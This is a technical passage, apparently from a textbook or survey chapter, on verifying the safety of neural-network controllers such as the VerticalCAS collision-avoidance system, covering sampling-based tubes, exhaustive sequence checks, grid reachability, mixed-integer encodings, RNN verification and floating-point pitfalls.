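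One test used an unstable oscillator and increased the noise in the "real" system by 38%. A 77% tube that did not account for the change contained only 56.52% of 10,000 real runs, while the widened tube contained 95.91%. The widened tube contained far more runs than guaranteed because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution within the limit, and most are less harmful than the worst.

The method's weak point is that engineers have to assume or estimate τ. In this test, the researchers could check it with 300,000 runs from both systems, but a team with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly. If τ is 0.225, the method cannot guarantee more than 77.5% for any tube.

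A new controller itself causes such a shift, because it takes the system to different states. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, a 2025 paper on planning among other agents, divides the states into small regions and calculates a separate error bound for each, assuming that errors change little within a region.

Huang and colleagues instead calibrate only the part of the behaviour that their model can't predict. They fit a simple linear model to recorded runs, feed it the controller's recorded inputs and score the remaining error. This error comes from noise and flaws in the model, so changing the controller affects it only through those flaws. The tube allows for every input in a specified range, whichever controller produces it. In tests on a five-dimensional linear system and a two-dimensional nonlinear one, average coverage stayed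 above 99% when the controller and initial states changed, whereas tubes calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The method still requires the noise distribution to stay the same.

### Runs outside the tube

If the tube does not touch the forbidden set, a run can be unsafe only by leaving the tube. The PAC version therefore guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, that a new run from the same distribution is unsafe with probability at most α. The guarantee is stronger if a set that contains every run avoids the forbidden set, because then no initial state or choice sequence in the model leads to failure.

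The earlier system with a sensor error, x′ = 0.9x − 0.2e, shows the difference. Suppose engineers start it at x = 1, calibrate with independent errors and obtain a 95% tube that extends 0.7 on either side of the prediction. At step 12, the tube runs from −0.42 to 0.98, but a constant error of −1.2 takes x to 2.005, which is in the forbidden set.

A set that contains every run is sometimes useless. Gaussian noise, for example, is unbounded, so any state is reachable after a single step, and a bounded tube can only give a probabilistic guarantee.

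Even without noise or environment choices, a tube that misses little probability can miss states that are far away. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many runs it takes to estimate the set of final states to within a distance r, so that no part of the true set is further than r from the estimate. In the worst case, the number grows roughly as

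(e^(LT) / r)ⁿ

where n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon and L limits how fast neighbouring runs can separate. Take an initial set with the volume of a ball of radius 1, with r = 0.1, LT = 1 and 95% confidence. Their lower bound is then about 210 runs for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that the number of runs needed to bound a probability is independent of n, because here every distant corner of the set counts, however improbable.

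The lower bound applies to independent random runs, so Liu and colleagues also tried choosing initial states adaptively on simulated robot arms. Their fitted trends imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many random runs with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. With adaptive choice, it takes about 7 times as many runs with four variables and 23 times as many with eight.

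## When every sequence can be checked

Even a large, well-targeted sample leaves some runs untried. A check has sequence coverage if it accounts for every allowed sequence up to the horizon, individually or in groups. Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, who introduced a set of closed-loop test problems for ACAS Xu, argue that neural networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone can exhaustively verify that they are safe.

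### Which sequences matter

Only a tiny fraction of the 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) conceivable ten-step output sequences for VerticalCAS can occur from a given initial state. The controller is deterministic, so only the pilot's choices create branching. From a single initial state, the pilot has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 choice sequences, and each one determines the whole run. These produce at most 3⁹ = 19,683 different output sequences, because the controller issues its tenth advisory before the pilot makes the tenth choice.

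Checking all 3.5 billion sequences would also give the wrong answer. One of them consists of advice to descend every second. If the intruder is 131 ft below and the ownship is already descending at 19.5 ft/s, two seconds of downward acceleration at g/3 reduce the gap to 70.5 ft. A check that included this sequence would reject every network, including those that would never give such advice.

Engineers also have to measure test coverage by the environment's choices, not the controller's outputs, because the same output sequence can be safe in one run and enter the forbidden set in another. In the earlier tree of 27 three-step paths, the controller issues CL1500 every second on every path, yet four of the 27 runs enter the forbidden set. A single test would cover the only output sequence and could miss all four.

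Checking every choice sequence from one initial state proves safety only for that state. The VerticalCAS benchmark allows any starting gap from 129 to 133 ft, so there are infinitely many initial states, each with its own tree. In the same example, with an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, three responses at g/4 reduce the gap by 31.3 ft. From 132 ft, every path is safe, but from 131 ft, the path with these three responses ends at 99.7 ft, inside the forbidden set. A complete check from 132 ft would therefore miss the unsafe path from 131 ft.

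As long as the advisories stay the same, reducing the starting gap reduces the gap at every later step by the same amount, so the run from 129 ft is enough to check the whole interval. But a different altitude can lead to a different advisory, and then the difference between runs no longer stays constant. Akintunde and colleagues therefore treat the altitude as an unknown and solve one optimisation problem for each sequence of choices.

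### Trying sequences one at a time

If the environment has b choices at each of T steps, there are bᵀ sequences to try. Ten steps of VerticalCAS, with three choices at each step, give 59,049 sequences, which are easy to check. Many of them begin the same way, so a program that walks through the tree of choices needs to run a network only once at each branching point, or 29,524 times in all. Each network has fewer than 2,000 weights, so this takes under 60 million multiplications.

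Twenty steps give 3²⁰ sequences, again about 3.5 billion. Covering all 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation would mean checking about 850 billion sequences from just one starting altitude.

The frozen-lake experiments of Akintunde and colleagues show this growth in practice. The version of their method that treats choice sequences separately took 3.4 seconds to prove that the agent avoids the holes for seven steps, 10.3 seconds for eight, 32.5 for nine and 111 for ten. If the time kept tripling with each added step, twenty steps would take about 76 days.

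Extra processors help only a little, since a perfect eightfold speed-up would extend the check by less than two steps in the same amount of time. Eight parallel processes took about half as long as one on the hardest VerticalCAS cases.

Finding a counterexample is often much quicker, because the program can stop at the first one. The same method took only 0.4 seconds to show that the agent on the frozen lake might not be on the goal tile at step ten.

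### Merging runs that meet

Many sequences lead to the same state. The state, the controller and the environment's later choices determine everything that can happen next, so a program can treat runs that reach the same state as one run from then on. The table shows how many choice sequences end on each tile of the frozen lake, using the same controller as before and starting from tile 1.

| Step | Sequences | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 4 | Tile 5 | Tile 6 | Tile 8 | Tile 9 |
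|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 81 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Three of the nine two-step sequences end on tile 1. In one, the agent slides against the edge twice. In the other two, it moves to tile 2 or tile 4 and then back in the direction the controller chose. The same tiles can follow all three sequences, so the program computes the successors of tile 1 once instead of three times. By step 4, it has 7 tiles to process instead of 81 sequences.

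The work is at most

number of states × choices per state × steps

For ten steps on the lake, the limit is 9 × 3 × 10 = 270 successor calculations. The actual number is 168, because the agent never reaches two of the tiles and takes a few steps to reach some of the others. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit to 540, while the number of sequences grows from 59,049 to 3.5 billion.

Different runs of VerticalCAS can also reach the same state. If the controller issues CL1500 every second, a pilot who accelerates at g/4, g/3 and g/4 in successive seconds ends up at exactly the same altitude and climb rate as one who accelerates at 7g/24, g/4 and 7g/24. From an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, the 243 possible acceleration sequences over the first five seconds lead to only 91 different states. Sequences share end states because the three accelerations are evenly spaced and the equations of motion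 are linear. If the pilot could choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, two runs would rarely reach exactly the same state.

Merging is correct only if the state includes everything that affects the future. Two VerticalCAS runs with the same altitude, climb rate and time remaining may have different previous advisories, so different networks will produce the next one. Pilot delay makes the state larger. Julian and Kochenderfer model it by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the last few seconds, so their program has to store the recent advisories along with each position. With a three-second delay, there could be up to 9³ = 729 versions of the same position.

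### Dividing a continuous state space into cells

When runs reach nearby states but never the same one, engineers can merge them by dividing the state space into cells and treating all the states in a cell alike. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS in 2019, using the cell-by-cell method described earlier. At each step, their program marks every cell that contains a possible next state, then continues from the marked cells. Katz and colleagues place it among several approaches from that period that combined tools for verifying a single network execution with existing reachability methods.

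The countdown and the previous advisory already take discrete values, so only the altitude and the climb rate had to be divided. This produced 3.65 million cells and required 32.8 million queries to an open-loop verifier, one for each combination of cell and advisory. The queries took 175 hours of processor time. The proof covered all altitudes within 3,000 ft, all climb rates up to 2,500 ft/min in either direction and 40 steps. For the ordinary climb and descend advisories, it covered every acceleration from g/4 to g/3, not just three values. Even with only three values at each step, there would be about 10¹⁹ sequences to check one at a time from each starting point.

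The proof showed that no near mid-air collision occurs at the end of the countdown. When the model let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2, the marked cells overlapped the collision region and the proof failed.

#### Why the network needs a verifier

Sampling points inside a cell may seem enough to find its possible outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer tested this on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. They divided its positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and compared three ways of finding the outputs:

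| Method | Outputs found, summed over all cells | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random points per cell | 344,126 | 172.9 |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73.0 |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 |

ReluVal and Reluplex are open-loop verifiers. Sampling missed one output in one cell, which would invalidate a proof if that output led to a forbidden state. Reluplex reported three extra outputs that occur just outside the cells' boundaries. This error was harmless and disappeared with a stricter numerical tolerance. More than 99% of the cells had only one possible output, so treating each of a cell's outputs as possible throughout the cell added little imprecision here.

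#### False alarms

Merging runs that have not reached the same state adds states that no run visits. Suppose the ownship is initially descending at 19.5 ft/s and the controller issues CL1500 throughout. From any allowed starting altitude, the gap at the end of each step is at least 106.1 ft. Now suppose the states are divided into cells that each span 10 ft of altitude and 5 ft/s of climb rate.

After one second, the most dangerous run has a gap of 113.5 ft and is descending at 11.5 ft/s. This state lies in the cell with gaps from 110 to 120 ft and descent rates from 10 to 15 ft/s. The method has to treat the whole cell as reachable, including the corner where the gap is 110 ft and the descent rate is 15 ft/s. From that corner, another acceleration of g/4 leads to a gap of 99.0 ft, which is inside the forbidden set, so the proof fails.

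With cells of 1 ft by 0.5 ft/s, the computed gap never falls below 105 ft and the proof succeeds, but this grid has 100 times as many cells as the coarser one.

Engineers can also reduce the error by describing the next region more precisely. A simple box around the next states combines the altitude from the weakest acceleration with the climb rate from the strongest, although no pilot can choose both at once. In Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the follow-up to their first paper, an additional equation removes most of these impossible combinations:

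2h′ + ḣ′ = 2h − ḣ

The acceleration has cancelled out, so this must hold whatever the pilot does. It cuts two corners off the box.

The follow-up used ReluVal and slightly larger networks. Its 52.5 million queries took 5.5 hours of processor time, about a fiftieth of the earlier time per query. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the range of accelerations until the proof failed. If the pilot responded exactly as expected, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when the countdown ended. If the response could differ by 5 ft/s² in either direction, the guaranteed separation was 101 ft. At 6 ft/s² it was 12 ft, too little to rule out a near mid-air collision. The failed proof didn't show that a collision was possible, because the imprecision of the cells might have caused the failure.

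The same method worked less well on HorizontalCAS, which directs aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. It divided two position coordinates and the relative heading of the aircraft into 74.1 million cells, and took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. The proof guaranteed 1,046 ft of separation if both aircraft followed the model exactly, but it failed when the range of allowed turn rates was slightly wider. Networks retrained to warn earlier passed with a leeway of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates.

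A position error of up to 5% made the network queries take about 100 times as long. It also prevented a proof, because in many cells the network could then output either "strong left" or "strong right". The analysis had to allow for a controller that kept switching between the two until the aircraft met.

### Checking only the worst choice

Instead of checking every sequence, one can follow a single run in which the environment always makes the most dangerous choice, as the "worst" rule does in the 2026 competition results for VerticalCAS. That run can stand for all the others if the system is monotone, meaning that a more dangerous state always leads to a more dangerous next state.

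To make this precise, write s ≼ z if state z is at least as dangerous as state s. The relation has to satisfy three conditions:

1. If s is in the forbidden set and s ≼ z, then z is in the forbidden set.
2. In every state, one choice leads to a next state at least as dangerous as those that follow from the other choices.
3. If s ≼ z, and the environment makes its worst choice in both states, the state that follows s is no more dangerous than the one that follows z.

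Any run starts out exactly as dangerous as the worst-choice run from the same initial state. If the worst-choice run is at least as dangerous after k steps, it still is after k + 1. By condition 2, switching the other run to its worst choice cannot make its next state less dangerous, and by condition 3, the resulting state is no more dangerous than the next state of the worst-choice run. So, by condition 1, if the worst-choice run never enters the forbidden set, no other run from that initial state does.

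These conditions hold for the first few seconds of VerticalCAS if the controller always issues CL1500. With the intruder below, one state is more dangerous than another if its gap is smaller or its climb rate is lower, and neither value is larger. An acceleration of g/4 gives the smallest gap and lowest climb rate at the next step. A smaller gap or lower climb rate now also leads to a smaller gap one second later. For condition 1, engineers must add to the forbidden set the states where the ownship has already passed below the intruder, which only makes the requirement stricter.

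#### How the controller can break the condition

Condition 3 depends on the controller's output in two states, so a change of advice can violate it. Suppose the intruder starts 129 ft below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5 ft/s, and the first advisory is CL1500. Suppose also that the controller responds to a small gap with the stronger advisory SCL1500, but switches to "clear of conflict" if the pilot has made a good start. These advisories are invented for the example and don't come from the trained networks.

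| | Pilot begins with g/4 | Pilot begins with g/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after one second | 113.5 ft | 114.9 ft |
| Second advisory | SCL1500 | COC |
| Second acceleration | g/3 | −g/8 |
| Gap after two seconds | 107.4 ft | 104.1 ft |
| Third advisory | SCL1500 | Any |
| Third acceleration | g/3 | g/3 at most |
| Gap after three seconds | 112.1 ft | 96.7 ft at most |

The worst-choice rule picks g/4 in the first second because this leaves the smaller gap, and the resulting run is safe. The run that begins with g/3 has a larger gap after one second, but the controller relaxes its advisory too soon, and by the third second no advisory can keep the aircraft more than 100 ft apart. Anyone who checked only the worst-choice run would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

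Julian and Kochenderfer found a related problem in networks they had trained. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, their analysis could no longer exclude a collision. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the controller advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder instead. The controller then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier instruction to descend. This can continue until the aircraft collide. Because the danger comes from late responses combined with changing advice, ranking the pilot's options one second at a time would be a poor way to look for it.

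They fixed this by preventing the controller from reversing its advice more than once. The cell method then proved the modified system safe with the same delay. For that proof, the state also had to include the number of reversals so far.

The worst disturbance may not be obvious, as the mountain car problem shows. A disturbance that always pushes the car away from its goal sometimes helps it, because the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore simulated a disturbance that always opposes the engine. In 10,000 runs for each size of disturbance, the car reached its goal as long as the disturbance was less than half the engine's full push. Their proof, which covers every pattern of disturbance up to a given size, succeeded only up to a quarter of the full push. They attribute part of the gap to the size of the cells. Another pattern of disturbance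 might also be worse than the one they simulated.

#### Making the shortcut sound

Engineers can use the worst-choice run in a proof if they first establish that the advice doesn't change. Take VerticalCAS with an initial descent of 19.5 ft/s. An open-loop verifier would have to confirm that the controller issues CL1500 throughout the initial interval and then throughout these boxes:

| Time | Gap (ft) | Climb rate (ft/s) |
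|---|---|---|
| After one second | 113.5 to 118.9 | −11.5 to −8.8 |
| After two seconds | 106.1 to 115.5 | −3.4 to 2.0 |

Each box contains every state the system can reach after a given sequence of advice. If the verifier succeeds, it proves that the run that starts at 129 ft and always accelerates at g/4 is the most dangerous for the first three seconds. The proof then covers all the starting altitudes and every acceleration between g/4 and g/3, including those that Akintunde and colleagues left out when they replaced the interval with three values.

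Condition 3 fails once the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, because the pilot then stops accelerating if the advisory repeats. A run at 24.9 ft/s gains at least another 8 ft/s, while one at 25.1 ft/s gains nothing, so the more dangerous run ends up climbing faster than the safer one. This does no harm as long as the advice stays the same, because the two aircraft are already moving apart. If the advice changes, engineers would have to check the later steps separately.

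### Tests that cover short orderings

Software testers also use the word "coverage" for methods that try only a small fraction of all sequences. In t-way sequence testing, the tests must together include every order of every t events, where t is a small number such as 2 or 3, but other events may occur in between. *Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the underlying construction, the sequence covering array, to a 2012 workshop paper.

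In *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* (2012), Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues address systems that receive several communication or sensor inputs, where a fault may depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. Ten events that each occur once can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. For one system, they didn't have the time or money to test every order, so they tested every order of three events instead.

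This can greatly reduce the number of tests. For t = 2, two tests are enough for any number of events, one with the events in some order and one with that order reversed. For four events, the tests ABCD and DCBA together cover every pair in both orders.

But neither test contains B before A before C. They would miss a fault that needs this order, even though they have full 2-way coverage. Testing all orders of three events would expose it, but could miss a fault that depends on four. The method works well if a few events are enough to trigger most faults.

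An unsafe run of a neural-network controller may instead depend on a long series of choices. In the earlier example, a pilot has to make the weakest response ten times in a row, so every step matters. Timing matters too, because a response one second later starts from a different altitude and may get different advice. A t-way test counts two events as in the right order no matter how much time passes between them.

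Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) extend the approach by generating t-way test sequences from a labelled transition system, a diagram showing which events can lead from one state to another. The tests therefore reflect what the system can do. They can reveal faults, but they leave longer combinations unchecked, so passing them doesn't prove that a forbidden state is unreachable.

### When full coverage is feasible

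Trying every sequence is practical when the environment has few choices and the horizon is short. A program that can check a trillion sequences can cover 25 steps with three choices each, 12 steps with ten choices or 6 steps with a hundred. For software that picks word fragments at random from a list of 50,000, it can cover only two steps. If there are infinitely many initial states, engineers also need a separate argument for the states between those they tried.

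For longer horizons, the number of different states matters more than the number of sequences. Merging runs works well if many of them reach the same states and the state doesn't have to include a long history. A continuous state space has to be divided into cells that are small enough for a useful proof and few enough to process, which limits the number of state variables.

The grid's cells can vary in size. Julian and Kochenderfer used small cells near the intruder and larger ones farther away. For HorizontalCAS, they also showed that the ownship can safely wait to respond until an intruder enters a certain region around the ownship, so decisions made while the intruder is outside that region don't affect safety and need less detailed analysis.

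The agent also needs some advantage over its environment. Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't verify HorizontalCAS when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because imprecision in each step let the intruder get closer in the analysis than it really could. If the intruder can actually outmanoeuvre the ownship, no refinement of the grid will produce a proof.

Even a safe system can be verified only if its safety margin is larger than the error that the cells introduce. In the VerticalCAS example with coarse cells, the real runs stayed about 6 ft clear of the forbidden set, but rounding added about 7 ft of error in two steps. If the margin is too small, engineers can use smaller cells, accept a weaker requirement, or follow the runs with sets whose shapes fit the real states more closely than a fixed grid does.

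## Exact checking over a fixed number of steps

Dividing the state space into cells adds rounding error, which alone can make a proof fail. Engineers can avoid this error by describing all runs of a fixed length with equations and inequalities, then having a computer search for a solution that ends in the forbidden set. If the controller is a ReLU network and the environment is piecewise linear, the description is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

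### Writing a network as constraints

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the function y = max(0, z) needs special treatment. Suppose z is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The encoding adds a binary variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0  
y ≥ z  
y ≤ z − l(1 − d)  
y ≤ ud

If d = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z. Together with the second line this gives y = z, and the first line requires z ≥ 0. If d = 0, the first and last lines give y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. Each value of d therefore selects one of ReLU's two straight pieces. If the bounds show that z never changes sign, only one piece is possible and no binary variable is needed.

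The earlier network with a narrow spike, which random testing would probably miss, needs three binary variables. Four of their eight combinations are contradictory, and three give an output of zero or a falling slope. The remaining combination, (1, 0, 0), gives an output of 10,000(x − 0.3704) for x between 0.3704 and 0.3705. A solver searching for an output of at least 0.5 can find a suitable x there, however narrow the spike is.

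Solvers usually avoid trying every combination by first letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats.

This works best when l and u are close together. When z = 0, the true value of y is 0, but the looser problem allows values up to 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and up to 5 with bounds of −10 and 10. Loose bounds therefore leave more false solutions for the solver to eliminate by branching.

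### A whole run as one program

To check whether a run can be in the forbidden set after k steps, engineers build the program as follows:

1. They create variables for the initial state and constrain them to the allowed initial set.
2. For each step, they add a fresh copy of the network, with the current state as its input.
3. They add the environment's equations, which link the state and the network's output to the next state.
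4. They require the state after step k to be in the forbidden set.

If some assignment of values satisfies every constraint, the program is feasible and those values describe a counterexample. If the program is infeasible, no run is in the forbidden set at step k. If it is infeasible for every step up to the horizon, the system is safe over that horizon.

The initial state is a variable, so one program covers a continuous set of initial states. In the earlier VerticalCAS run with an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, three responses to CL1500 at g/4 change a starting gap of G ft to G − 31.275 ft. The constraints require G to be between 129 and 133 and the final gap to be 100 ft or less, and any G from 129 to 131.275 satisfies them. With an initial descent of 19.5 ft/s, the final gap is G − 22.275 ft, so G would have to be at most 122.275. This contradicts the lower limit of 129, so no starting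 altitude in the range satisfies the constraints.

In the actual program, the network's constraints determine the advisories. Each VerticalCAS network has 100 ReLUs, so a single ten-step choice sequence can require up to 1,000 binary variables before the program selects any advisories. The selected advisory must score at least as high as the other eight, and each step must use the network that belongs to the previous advisory. In the worst case, the program must include all nine networks at every step, with nine more binary variables to choose among them.

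The pilot's acceleration can also be a variable. The equations of motion are linear in it, so a safety check could allow any value from g/4 to g/3 instead of three values, and the program would cover infinitely many choice sequences. Akintunde and colleagues require a finite number of successors because they also check more complicated specifications, some of which need a separate copy of the constraints for each successor.

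### Bounded CTL

Akintunde and colleagues build the agent from one or more ReLU networks and place it in the branching environment described earlier. The agent and the environment must both be piecewise linear, and linear constraints must describe the initial states.

Specifications are written in bounded CTL, a restricted version of computation tree logic. The simplest statements are linear inequalities about a state, such as "the relative altitude is more than 100". Larger statements combine these with "and", "or" and two operators:

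- "after k steps on some path";
- "after k steps on all paths".

The operators can be nested. For example, an engineer could specify that whatever the pilot does for three seconds, some sequence of responses then leads to a gap of more than 200 ft five seconds later. Ordinary CTL also has an "eventually" operator with no limit on the number of steps, and no algorithm can decide every specification that uses it.

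To verify a specification, the method searches for an initial state that satisfies its negation. The negation of "all paths are safe" is "some path is unsafe", so the program describes only one path, and its size grows linearly with the horizon. But the negation of "some path is safe" is "all paths are unsafe", so the program has to describe the whole tree, which can have bᵏ branches after k steps if each state has b successors.

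### How hard the problem is

Akintunde and colleagues also studied how the difficulty of verification grows with the size of the network, the environment and the specification. Checking safety over a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete. If the system is unsafe, an initial state and one path from it are enough to prove it, and a computer can check them quickly. But every known algorithm for coNP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Even a one-step check is hard, because deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete.

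They proved a lower and an upper bound on the difficulty of checking bounded CTL as a whole. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The proof encodes logical formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that..." as verification problems. The environment sets one variable to true or false at each step, and the network evaluates the formula at the end. CTL expresses "for every" as "on all paths" and "there is" as "on some path".

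The upper bound on the problem's complexity is coNEXPTIME. This means that whenever a specification fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time, although the evidence may be exponentially large. The exact complexity lies somewhere between the lower and upper bounds. Both bounds describe the worst case, and many individual problems are far easier.

### One program or many

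Akintunde and colleagues implemented two ways of handling the environment's choices. Their monolithic method puts every choice into a single program. For VerticalCAS, it adds three binary variables per step, one for each acceleration, and requires exactly one of them to be 1. The variable set to 1 switches on the equations of motion for its acceleration.

The compositional method writes a separate program for each choice sequence. It can solve these programs one at a time or in parallel, and it stops as soon as it finds a feasible one. It also calculates bounds on the states before calling the solver. If the relative altitude must lie between −116 and −112 ft, for example, the state can't be in the forbidden set, so the method discards the program without solving it.

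In the 2020 version of the work, Akintunde and colleagues reported the size of these programs. For six steps of VerticalCAS, the monolithic program had 17,951 variables and 22,116 constraints. The compositional method used 729 programs. The largest had 17,933 variables, only 18 fewer than the monolithic program, because it didn't need the three choice variables at each step.

The table compares running times from both versions. The compositional method ran on either one process or eight. The VerticalCAS rows cover safety at the last step only, and the frozen-lake rows cover avoiding the holes at every step.

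| Problem | Monolithic | Compositional, one process | Compositional, eight processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, −19.5 ft/s, 6 steps (2020) | Over 2 hours | 2,174 s | 797 s |
| VerticalCAS, −19.5 ft/s, 6 steps (2021) | 0.18 s | 1.63 s | 1.67 s |
| VerticalCAS, −19.5 ft/s, 10 steps (2021) | 0.48 s | 170 s | 172 s |
| VerticalCAS, −39.5 ft/s, 10 steps (2021) | 1,302 s | 1,855 s | 1,109 s |
| VerticalCAS, −43.5 ft/s, 10 steps (2021) | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |
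| Frozen lake, 8 steps (2021) | 3,476 s | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Frozen lake, 10 steps (2021) | Over 1 hour | 111 s | 113 s |

On the first problem, the monolithic method became at least 40,000 times as fast in a year. The computer and the solver were newer, but most of the gain probably came from better bounds. The 2021 version leaves out the network for any advisory that can't have been the previous one. When the bounds leave only one possible advisory, they also narrow the ranges of the pilot's acceleration and the next state, which tightens the bounds for the following step.

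Extra processes made no difference in the easier 2021 cases because the bounds had already ruled out every sequence, so there was nothing left to solve. The compositional method still took almost three minutes for ten steps because it had to generate the sequences before discarding them.

The hardest cases have initial descent rates of about 39 ft/s or more. The ownship descends far into the forbidden set and may or may not have climbed out after nine or ten seconds. Akintunde and colleagues suspect that these initial states lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. For such states, the bounds are too loose to determine whether they are safe, so the solver has to branch many times.

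On the frozen lake, the monolithic method did much worse, even though the network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The state is nine numbers, 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. If the agent tries to move down from tile 5, it can end up on tile 4, 6 or 8. The compositional method follows each possibility separately, so the agent is on one definite tile in each case. The monolithic method has to allow any value from 0 to 1 for all three tiles, which includes impossible states such as being on all three at once, and its bounds become looser at every step.

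### Controllers with memory

The controllers so far have no memory. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, feeds some of its earlier values back into itself:

yₜ = max(0, Wxₜ + Vyₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the layer's input at step t, yₜ is its output, W and V are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants. The layer also uses yₜ as memory for the next step, so the state in a reachability check must include yₜ.

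An earlier method unrolled the RNN into an equivalent feed-forward network, which quickly grows too large as the number of steps increases. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) instead keep the memory from each step as variables in the program and use them to define the next step's memory. This needs fewer variables than unrolling and remains sound and complete for piecewise-linear systems over a fixed horizon.

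A follow-up by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extends the method to several agents and adds a first step that checks whether bounds alone can settle each question. If they can't, the bounds can still simplify the program by showing that some ReLUs stay on one linear piece.

One of their examples shows why bounds may not be enough. A small RNN has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 at every step. It computes

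a = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  
zₜ = max(0, a − b + zₜ₋₁)

with z₀ = 0. Taken separately, a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 2, so a − b could apparently be as high as 1. The upper bound on z then rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. But a and b depend on the same inputs, and a is never larger than b, so z is always 0. The exact program retains this connection and proves that z stays at or below 2 at step 3, which the bounds alone can't show.

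Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with wind, using an RNN with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The question was whether the lander's tilt would be below a limit after a given number of steps. They tried three limits, and the table gives the range of times:

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 7,972–8,649 s | Over 10,000 s |
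| Recursive program | 78–84 s | 1,392–2,241 s |
| Recursive program with bounds | 50–56 s | 396–553 s |

The paper reports that adding bounds makes checking around ten times faster at later steps, but based on these times, it is about four times faster at ten steps. In another test, where two or four agents had to reach landmarks, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

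### Where exactness is lost

These methods are exact only for piecewise-linear systems. Lunar Lander's equations contain trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. The verdict then applies to the approximate system and may be wrong for the original.

Engineers can make the approximation as accurate as they like by using more segments, but this generally adds binary variables at every step. If they replace x² between 0 and 1 with n straight segments of equal width, the largest error is 1/(4n²), which is about 0.016 for four segments and 0.004 for eight. To keep a proof sound for the original system, engineers can let the environment add any error up to the largest error. The method may then report a counterexample that the original system can't produce.

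Computers also use floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that rounding makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of its operations. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software.

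Solvers also introduce error. Akintunde and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi, which by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶. This can matter when a run only just satisfies or violates a requirement. Suppose the intruder starts 129 ft below, the ownship is descending at 39 ft/s, and the controller issues CL1500 every second. If the pilot accelerates at g/4 until the ownship complies with the advisory, the gap after nine seconds is exactly 100 ft, which is on the edge of the forbidden set, so a rounding error in the last digit could change the verdict.

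Small errors can also grow from step to step, as in the earlier system x′ = 1.5x.

Engineers can catch a false counterexample by replaying it, but a false proof leaves them nothing to replay. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false proofs occur in practice. They tested MIPVerify, a supposedly complete verifier that uses Gurobi, on image classifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small alteration would change its classification. Then they used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to being classified differently, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the network's classification. The resulting image was within the range that the verifier had certified as safe.

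A search over all initial states and choices also looks for the most extreme case, even though nobody attacks a collision-avoidance system in quite this way. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting the solver's settings can't fix the problem. A safety margin helps only if someone has proved that the total numerical error is smaller than the margin. They recommend that verifiers account for rounding both in their own calculations and in the deployed network, or that developers use quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. Exact solvers for mixed-integer programs existed in 2020, but they were slow, and nobody had yet applied them to neural networks.

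## Enclosing the reachable set

Exact programs slow down sharply as the horizon grows, and they work only with piecewise-linear equations. Many tools instead enclose the reachable states in sets that may be somewhat too large but are much easier to compute.

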